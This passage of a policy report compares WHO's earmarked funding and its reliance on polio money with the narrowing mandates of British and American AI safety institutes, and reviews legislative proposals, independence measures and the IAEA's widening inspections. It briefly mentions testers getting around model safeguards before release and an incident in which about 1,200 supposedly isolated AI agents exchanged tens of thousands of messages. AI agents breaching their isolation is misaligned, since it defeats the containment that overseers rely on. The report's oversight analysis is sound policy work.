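| Noncommunicable diseases, such as cancer | 8% ($77 million) | 3.9% ($127 million) | 4.8% |
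| Injuries | 4.7% ($45 million) | 3.4% ($111 million) | 3.7% |

Sridhar and Woods say that the WHO spent its dues roughly in proportion to the harm each group of conditions does. That overstates the match, since noncommunicable diseases cause most of the world's deaths but received only a third as much of the dues as infectious diseases. Voluntary money matched the harm even less closely.

Donors gave more for noncommunicable diseases than WHO spent on them from dues, so earmarking did not take money away from the subject, but it did make the subject a smaller part of a much larger organisation. Whether that counts as narrowing depends on what WHO's managers and experts had time for, which the budget does not show.

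Unequal funding can also leave gaps that don't show in the total. A paper for a working group of WHO members describes "pockets of poverty", programmes and offices that stay short of money while others have more than they need. If donors give $150 million for a malaria programme that needs $100 million, and nothing for a mental health programme that needs $50 million, their combined budget looks fully funded.

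Donors' control still has limits. The director-general appoints WHO's expert panels and receives their reports, so the organisation's managers know more than any single government. Countries in each of WHO's six regions elect a regional director who controls staff appointments there, which makes spending hard to monitor from outside. Sridhar and Woods therefore conclude that earmarking has changed WHO's incentives more than it has reduced its independence.

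### Measuring the effects of earmarking

Erin Graham, in *Money and multilateralism*, argues that funding rules help determine who governs an organisation. The UN became more bilateral as it came to rely on restricted voluntary money, because each donor could make its own arrangement with the staff. Columbia SIPA's *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, which introduces her book on the subject, notes that the UN's governing bodies do not directly control earmarked funds. A member can therefore keep its vote in an organisation but lose influence over it.

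Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, tested whether earmarking affects performance by comparing 7,571 projects that five development organisations approved between 1990 and 2020. The World Bank ran more than four fifths of the projects, and WHO was not in the sample. Evaluators had rated the organisation's performance on each project, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 1 to 6.

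World Bank projects with some earmarked money scored about 0.07 points lower than others, after allowing for country, sector and year. They also cost about 1.5 times as much to supervise, which fits the researchers' theory that extra reporting to donors takes up staff time.

Donors might earmark money for favourite projects that would have gone badly anyway. To allow for this, Heinzel and colleagues used the fact that some types of World Bank loan attract much more earmarked money than others. The estimated loss then grew to almost half a point. The two estimates differ so much that the true size of the effect is uncertain. Of the other four organisations, only the African Development Bank had a statistically significant loss.

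Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2024), in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations*, studied whole organisations, using 64 assessments of 32 bodies from 2009 to 2021. They separated process, such as planning and managing staff, from outcomes. An increase of one standard deviation in earmarked funding was associated with a drop of over a third of a standard deviation in the process score. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average organisation from the 50th percentile to about the 37th. As an example of the paperwork, they cite the 3,000 reports that WHO prepared for individual donors in 2016.

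Earmarking seems to make organisations less efficient, but neither study found a reliable effect on final results, so the evidence that people receive worse help is weak. The studies also did not measure mandate drift. An organisation that did a few tasks very efficiently could earn excellent project ratings while neglecting the rest of its constitution.

### What polio money paid for

The name of a budget line can be misleading, as WHO's polio money shows. WHO works on polio through the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes the Gates Foundation. In 2014, polio money paid 7,283 people at WHO, most of them without staff contracts, according to IP-Watch's *WHO faces big impact on workers, costs as polio strategy ends* (2014). Polio accounted for about 27% of WHO's spending in 2016, and 44% of its spending in the African region, according to Devex's *As polio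 approaches elimination, transition poses risk*.

Many of these people did much more than fight polio. *Navigating Complexity* (2021), a report by the programme's transition monitoring board (TIMB), lists their other work, including laboratories and surveillance for other diseases, routine immunisation, the introduction of new vaccines and preparation for emergencies. In a survey, 467 managers reported that polio-funded staff spent 47% of their time strengthening other immunisation work. WHO also used the polio network against Covid-19 within weeks of the first reports.

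In August 2016 WHO had 1,112 staff in polio-funded posts, almost three quarters of them in Africa. If the survey's average applied to them, their work on other vaccines would have equaled more than 500 full-time jobs. A donor who paid for polio work was therefore also paying for part of a general health service, so spending figures overstate how far WHO's work had narrowed.

But the arrangement made the general work depend on funding for a disease that everyone wanted to eliminate. In 2017 WHO's members noted the reliance on polio money "with great concern", and TIMB (2025) recalls its warning that a badly managed exit could do more damage than polio itself. In Nigeria in 2021, for example, WHO's office expected polio funding to fall soon and began to hand over essential functions, but the government could not take on all of them. GPEI's *PPG Surveillance Deep Dive 1 Co-Chair Statement* (2022)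 records a slight decline in the quality of polio surveillance. Transition planning was still under way in May 2026, when partners at the Assembly backed moving core functions into national health systems, according to fundsforNGOs (2026).

### Why donors earmark

Defenders of earmarking say it brings in extra money, lets governments show taxpayers what they bought and supports innovation, according to Global Governance Forum's *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations*. The first claim has good support. Heinzel and colleagues found that earmarked development money mainly added to core funding, which stayed largely stable. A parliament that would reject a larger general payment to WHO may well approve money for polio vaccines, because it can ask how many children received them.

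Earmarking has a more mixed effect on accountability. Each donor can check its own project, but nobody has to answer for the subjects that no donor chose. CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* reports that the Gates Foundation supplied 9.5% of WHO's revenue from 2010 to 2023, for work the foundation defined. The foundation has no vote in the World Health Assembly and cannot change WHO's constitution, so it is a funder rather than a principal.

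The main uncertainty is what members would have done without the extra money. They might have let WHO shrink, in which case earmarking saved much of its work. Or they might have raised their dues, because they could no longer rely on donors to pay for new programmes.

### Higher dues and the loss of the largest payer

In May 2022 members decided to reverse part of the change. They agreed that by 2030 dues should cover half of the base budget, the part that pays for WHO's main health programmes and its offices. An independent panel on pandemics had recommended two thirds. Bjoern Kuemmel, who led the working group behind the decision, described a "huge discrepancy" between what members expected of WHO and how they funded it (Medical Xpress, 2022).

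The first step was a 20% rise in dues for the 2024–25 budget of $6.83 billion, according to Down To Earth's *WHO member states agree on $6.83 billion funding for 2 years*. That would raise dues from $957 million to about $1.15 billion, or only 17% of the total. Even if members reach their target, polio and emergency appeals will remain outside the base budget.

WHO has also started holding an "investment round" to attract voluntary money. Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng (2024), in *WHO's 'Investment Round'*, trace the method to bodies such as the Global Fund, which begin by telling donors what measurable results their money will bring. Even if WHO wins flexible money this way, it may still feel pressure to favour work with measurable results, as the multitask problem predicts.

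Dues are not fully secure either. When Halfdan Mahler was WHO's director-general, the United States withheld some of its payments to UN agencies, a practice he called "financial hostage". People's Health Movement (2018), a campaign network, says many people linked the withholding to WHO's list of essential medicines, which American drug companies opposed.

In 2025 the United States was withdrawing from WHO, and Germany and Britain were also cutting their funding for polio, according to Geo News' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%*. The American share had been $219 million of the $957 million in dues. Without it, a 20% rise in every other member's dues would bring the total to about $886 million, less than WHO collected before the rise.

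The polio programme shows how such losses can affect a mandate. Health Policy Watch's *Polio Eradication Imperiled by $2.3 Billion Funding Gap* quotes a WHO regional director, Hanan Balkhy, as putting the American loss to the programme at $133 million. She also regretted the loss of technical support from American agencies. For 2026 the partners approved a budget of $786 million, recorded in GPEI's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025). The Star's *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* (2025) reported what they would protect and reduce:

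| Protected or expanded | Reduced |
|---|---|
| Surveillance and vaccination where the risk of polio is high | Work in areas where the risk is lower |
| Joint work with other campaigns, such as measles | Vaccine per child, in places, by using smaller doses |

These are sensible choices for a programme that must eradicate polio. But in the survey of managers, polio-funded staff spent less of their time on polio in countries that had stopped the wild virus. Cuts in lower-risk areas may therefore fall most heavily on the other health work those staff do. The smaller doses need not harm anyone, since studies have found they still protect children.

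### Gradual change without a decision

Resource dependence explains WHO's change better than any other theory, because the organization's work grew in the areas that donors funded. Control by principals explains how this became possible, since the Assembly froze members' dues. The members made that decision together, but the emphasis on infectious diseases over cancer resulted from hundreds of separate agreements. WHO signed 1,300 agreements for voluntary contributions in 2021 alone.

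An AI institute funded by one government is less likely than WHO to have donors pull its work in several directions, because the ministers who write its remit also supply its money. But it could lose its whole budget in one decision, whereas the member that WHO lost paid 23% of its dues.

Access to AI models works more like an earmarked gift, since a developer can allow some tests of a model and not others. Researchers could look for the effect of such terms with the method Sridhar and Woods applied to WHO, comparing the risks an institute studies using models anyone can download with those it studies using models that companies give it access to. If it studied many risks with the downloadable models but almost only cyber risks with the companies' models, the companies' terms would probably be shaping its work.

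The polio programme is also a reason for caution before cutting a subject that seems overfunded. An institute's cyber team, for example, might employ the engineers who maintain the testing software for every other team, so closing that team to make room for neglected risks could leave the institute less able to test for those risks.

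## Whether a narrow mandate is a fault, and how mandates have been protected or widened

A narrow mandate does little harm if someone else covers what it leaves out, so the dispute over AI institutes is partly about what they do well and who else could do the rest. In 2025 and 2026, lawmakers and campaigners in the United States and Britain made several proposals to protect the institutes or widen their work. None of the main proposals is known to have become law by the start of December 2026.

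### The case for staying narrow

Skilled staff are the scarcest resource. In 2024 CSIS pointed out that few government officials could credibly claim expertise in AI safety, and that the G7, the OECD, the UN and the standards bodies were all asking for their time. Governments also pay these specialists less than companies do. If an institute has twelve people who can test for biological risks and assigns three of them to write guidance on bias, it loses a quarter of its capacity for biological testing, and the guidance may not be very good.

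Money might solve this problem. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and the results will soon provide some evidence. If the institute still cannot hire enough people for its existing work, a wider remit would probably stretch it too far.

Specialising also brings credibility. By May 2026 the British institute's roughly 100 staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, The Indian Express reported. A company can dismiss a general complaint about its product more easily than evidence that the product gives out a working recipe for anthrax. But the institute also had more money and better access than most of its counterparts, so its narrow focus may not be the reason for its success. A fairer test would be to have outside experts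 compare the institute's security research from before and after the government narrowed its remit in 2025, without telling them the dates.

A narrow body may also be easier for a new government to keep. The Republican congressman Jay Obernolte said in January 2026 that the American centre had "many of the same functions" under Biden and Trump. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that Congress should make it permanent, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. A centre known for its work on bias would have been an easier target in 2025. Still, the survival of one or two institutes is weak evidence. A better test would be to list all the AI offices that existed under Biden and check whether those with wide remits closed more often.

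Rivals can often agree on a modest technical body when they would not agree on a regulator. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter asking Congress to authorise the American institute, and CSIS presented the letter as a sign of industry support. The companies may have supported the institute partly because it had no power to restrict them. Their support would be more convincing if it continued after the institute's findings had delayed a profitable product.

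Finally, other bodies may be better placed to do the remaining work. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, a junior minister, was asked in a parliamentary question whether Kyle planned to give the British institute statutory powers. Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. This makes good sense, since a medical regulator knows more about hospitals than a team of security testers does. The institute's founding text also supports some division of labour, since the UK government treated national security tests, but not tests for bias, as work that only governments could do.

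This last argument is the easiest to check. For each subject an institute has dropped, ministers should be able to name the body now responsible, its budget and at least one advanced model it has tested.

### The case against

Some risks arise before any point of use, such as a company losing control of a model that it runs only on its own computers. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that a joint committee of MPs and peers found that British regulators had no power to test AI systems before release or to block a dangerous one.

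The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion that November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including weak controls on models that companies use internally and on models that cannot be recalled once copied. Either problem would be hard to assign to a regulator of banks or hospitals. An investigator could test how serious the gaps are by checking which public body, if any, had a duty to prevent each major AI incident of 2026.

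Testing can also fail to change what a company does. One member of the House of Lords complained that the British institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 before their launch, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway. According to Hansard, the minister replied that the government had used the findings to advise companies and regulators. This may have helped potential victims prepare, but it did not restrict Anthropic.

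The complaint is not conclusive, because a company can fix a fault before release and no model resists every attack. The institute could resolve this by retesting released models and publishing what share of the serious faults it had reported were still there. If 15 of 20 remained at launch, voluntary advice would clearly be too weak, but if only two remained, a power to block releases would be less urgent.

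Another objection is that institutes may test what is easy to measure and then turn those tests into standards. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* (2026). Evaluators would learn little about how such a group behaves by testing a single agent in a sealed environment. This objection will be hard to answer if most serious incidents turn out to involve behaviour nobody had tested for.

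The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) recommended testing AI systems where people use them, in collaboration with each sector's regulators. Such tests would be more realistic but slower and harder to compare.

The same article argued that the British institute's approach did not provide appropriate assurance that systems were safe. The institute's testing may reassure people anyway. CSIS suggested in 2024 that companies could tell customers their models had passed an institute's tests, as American carmakers advertise their crash ratings. But the agency that issues those ratings also sets binding safety rules and can order recalls. The British institute has no pass mark, but a company could still make "tested by the government" sound like approval.

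Researchers could find out whether this matters by offering the same AI product to two groups of buyers and telling one group that a government institute had tested it. If that group took fewer precautions, the label would be harmful. Britain and the United States may have reduced the danger by taking "safety" out of their institutes' names.

These objections mostly concern the whole system of oversight, while the arguments for narrowness concern one institute. A government could accept both by keeping its testers specialised and giving the missing tasks and powers to someone else. On present evidence, the weakest part of the case for narrowness is the claim that others are already doing the remaining work.

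### Proposals to put the institutes in law

A body that was not created by law depends on the ministers and departments of the day. Mondaq notes that the British ministry that housed the institute no longer exists. The American centre's tasks changed with a single announcement. A law would not make either body permanent, but the government would need the legislature's consent to close it or rewrite its duties.

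| Proposal | Main change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act, US Senate | Puts the American centre in law | Introduced in February 2026; an earlier version cleared committee in 2024 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, US House | Puts the centre in law, with $20 million and a study of its future | Cleared committee in summer 2026; no floor vote by mid-September |
| Great American AI Act, US House | Gives the centre $100 million a year for three years | Draft published in June 2026, then split into 11 bills |
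| FRONTIER Act, US House | Requires outside reviews and incident reports from developers | Introduced in July 2026; under revision in November |
| Amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, UK | Give the British institute a role in regulating digital services | Members of the Lords proposed them by August 2026 |
| AI Safety and Security Bill, UK | Creates a regulator separate from the institute | A Commons committee recommended it in November 2026 |

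The Senate bill has support from both parties. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* (2026) reports that it would also require NIST to develop red-teaming and ways to detect AI-made content. The House bill is more modest and would largely confirm what the centre already does, which Transformer expects to help with recruitment. The science committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

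But a statute can preserve a narrow mandate as easily as a wide one. Kratsios supported making the centre permanent and said it should focus on standards. If Congress wrote that focus into law, a later president who wanted more research on loss of control might have to ask Congress to amend the law. Legislators could avoid this by listing the duties the centre must perform and letting it add others.

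Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a nearly 270-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* (2026), the centre would write voluntary standards, evaluate systems and monitor progress in AI. The main objection was to another part of the draft, which would override state laws on how companies develop AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

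The authors then split the draft so that each part could go to the right committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped to recombine the parts for a vote in December. The Democrats' victory in November has changed the bargaining. Lau and colleagues write that Trahan may now advance the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, in a version that would override only less strict state laws.

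Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) complained that Britain still had neither an AI bill nor a consultation on one 20 months after Labour's first legislative programme of July 2024. In September 2026 the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the Commons committee only that he was keeping the "full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

Members of the Lords tried to use a cybersecurity bill instead. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal by Lord Tarassenko that digital companies relying on AI be required to follow guidance from the institute as well as from the Information Commission. Another, by Baroness Kidron, would let either body apply the rules to a small company that posed a disproportionate risk. These amendments would give the institute legal influence, but mainly over cybersecurity, the field it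 already covers best.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding limits on advanced AI, proposed in 2025 that the British institute become the regulator, but the Commons committee prefers a separate body. Companies may speak more openly to testers who cannot punish them, which is a good reason for separation. However, a separate regulator can ignore the testers, as American officials reportedly did in 2026. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to respond in writing to every serious finding.

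### Money, independence and publication

Multi-year funding spares an institute from having to justify itself every year. WHO's members are raising their dues for a similar reason. The Great American AI Act would authorise three years of funding for the American centre, but authorisation only permits the spending. Separate committees in Congress would still decide each year how much the centre receives.

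This difference has already cost the centre funding. Some members of the House wanted to put closer to $100 million into the AI Security and Innovation Act. Transformer reports that a procedural rule stopped them, because the House's spending committee had set a ceiling of $20 million, which is twice the centre's regular budget.

Secure funding protects an institute's size better than its range of subjects. It would not have stopped Kyle from removing bias from the British remit. Parliament could reserve a share of the budget for neglected risks, but that would make it harder for the institute to move money when a new danger appeared.

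An independent board could protect an institute's director and research plan. If a seven-member board with staggered six-year terms had to approve the dismissal of a director, a White House that disliked a new director's former employer could not remove him in four days. The board would need binding authority, since an advisory panel could only object afterwards. But its members might come mostly from the AI industry, because many of the experts work there.

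The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that federally funded research centres check American cyber tests, which would offer a different kind of independence. The centres do not depend on money from AI developers, so they have no financial interest in the result. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, which would limit the extra cost. However, they work under contract for the Defense Department and have long-standing ties to the agencies they would be checking, so the plan would protect the tests from company influence better than from government influence.

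A duty to publish would have helped when White House officials reportedly told the American centre to stop publishing its assessments in June 2026. Congress could require a short public summary of each evaluation within, say, 90 days, without sensitive technical details. In Britain, the institute published its November letter warning about the risks of advanced AI because Prime Minister Burnham asked it to, according to 10 Downing Street, and a less worried prime minister could have kept it private.

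Scheduled reviews would force governments to reconsider a mandate openly. The House bill would require a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and whether it needs more money and authority. Such a review can lead to a wider mandate or give opponents an occasion to attack the existing one. It would be most useful if the law required reviewers to list the risks the centre had stopped studying and say who was covering them.

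### A legal right of access

Calls for a firmer right to test models predate the current dispute. In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access to its models before release, and to publish the developer's reasons. Naming companies would be quick and inexpensive. It might embarrass a company with British customers, but it would have less effect on one following a White House request.

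The 2026 Commons committee wants developers of high-risk systems to give independent evaluators meaningful access. A major change to a system would trigger another assessment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. This matters because a company can update a model many times after its first release.

American lawmakers have considered relying on private auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies training the most powerful models would have to submit to review by independent verification organisations. One section of the Great American AI Act would move the centre out of NIST and have it license and oversee these organisations. According to Transformer, a company would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The plan would give auditors access without requiring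 anyone to act on their findings. If developers could choose and pay their own auditors, they might favour lenient ones.

### Supporting a British testing industry

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to help private companies become trusted testers. They say Britain's assurance sector already supports 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government has estimated that the sector could be worth almost £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support.

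Under the proposal, the institute would develop its Inspect software into a tool for the whole industry, so that new testing companies would not have to build their own. It would also help define what the government should require when it buys tests for power stations or other essential services. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify companies that met those requirements. Separately, the institute would work with ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research, on problems such as identifying AI agents and tracing their actions.

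This plan was published in a personal capacity, and ministers are not known to have adopted it. It has some political appeal, since the Commons committee also sees AI testing as a possible export industry.

Besides the strain on staff, the institute could face a conflict of interest. If its success depended partly on the growth of British testing companies, it might hesitate to say that their tests were poor. Parliament could reduce this problem by leaving certification entirely to the accreditation service and asking the institute to publish checks on the certified companies' work.

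### How the IAEA's inspections widened

Since its statute took effect in 1957, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and also ensure, as far as it can, that the help it provides does not serve a military purpose. Its inspections became much more important after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use.

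In practice, inspectors concentrated on the material and sites that governments declared. Iraq was a member of the treaty and accepted these inspections. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider rights to search the country, and inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre they had been visiting for years.

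The IAEA's agreements with governments already covered all nuclear material, declared or not, so its mandate had been narrower in practice than in law. In 1992 its board, which represents member states, reaffirmed that the agency could request special inspections of undeclared sites. North Korea refused such a request the following year, which showed that the existing powers had limits.

IAEA staff then separated the improvements they could make under existing agreements from those that needed new legal authority. The board approved the second group in May 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts the protocol must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, some research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which may contain traces of secret enrichment.

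The discovery in Iraq created the pressure for reform, but it did not by itself change the rules in other countries. Member states had to approve a new protocol, and each state then had to accept it for itself. Some still have not, so the IAEA does not have the same powers everywhere. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 and has twice applied it voluntarily and then stopped, most recently in 2021.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an international AI agency with a similar double task. It would share the benefits of AI, and it would also set safeguards and monitor whether countries followed them. He expected it to grow out of the network of institutes and the AI summits, then begin monitoring and inspecting data centres. Members would encourage other countries to join by allowing exports of the most advanced AI chips only to countries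 that complied.

By 2026 the early steps had stalled because the network had limited itself to measurement methods and the summits had dropped their work on risk thresholds. Burnham hopes to restart international talks by agreeing a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One aim is for independent experts to check how developers manage risks. The Commons committee has asked ministers to examine whether a treaty could support such cooperation. The AI incidents of 2026 have created some pressure for a treaty, but American consent looks doubtful.

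Inspection might be easier for AI than for nuclear technology in one respect. Belfield notes that many of the steps in making advanced chips have only one to three companies each, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. His plan assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power, and he acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if they did not. Theft would also be harder to detect than it is for nuclear inspectors, who can find that stolen uranium is missing, because a thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place.
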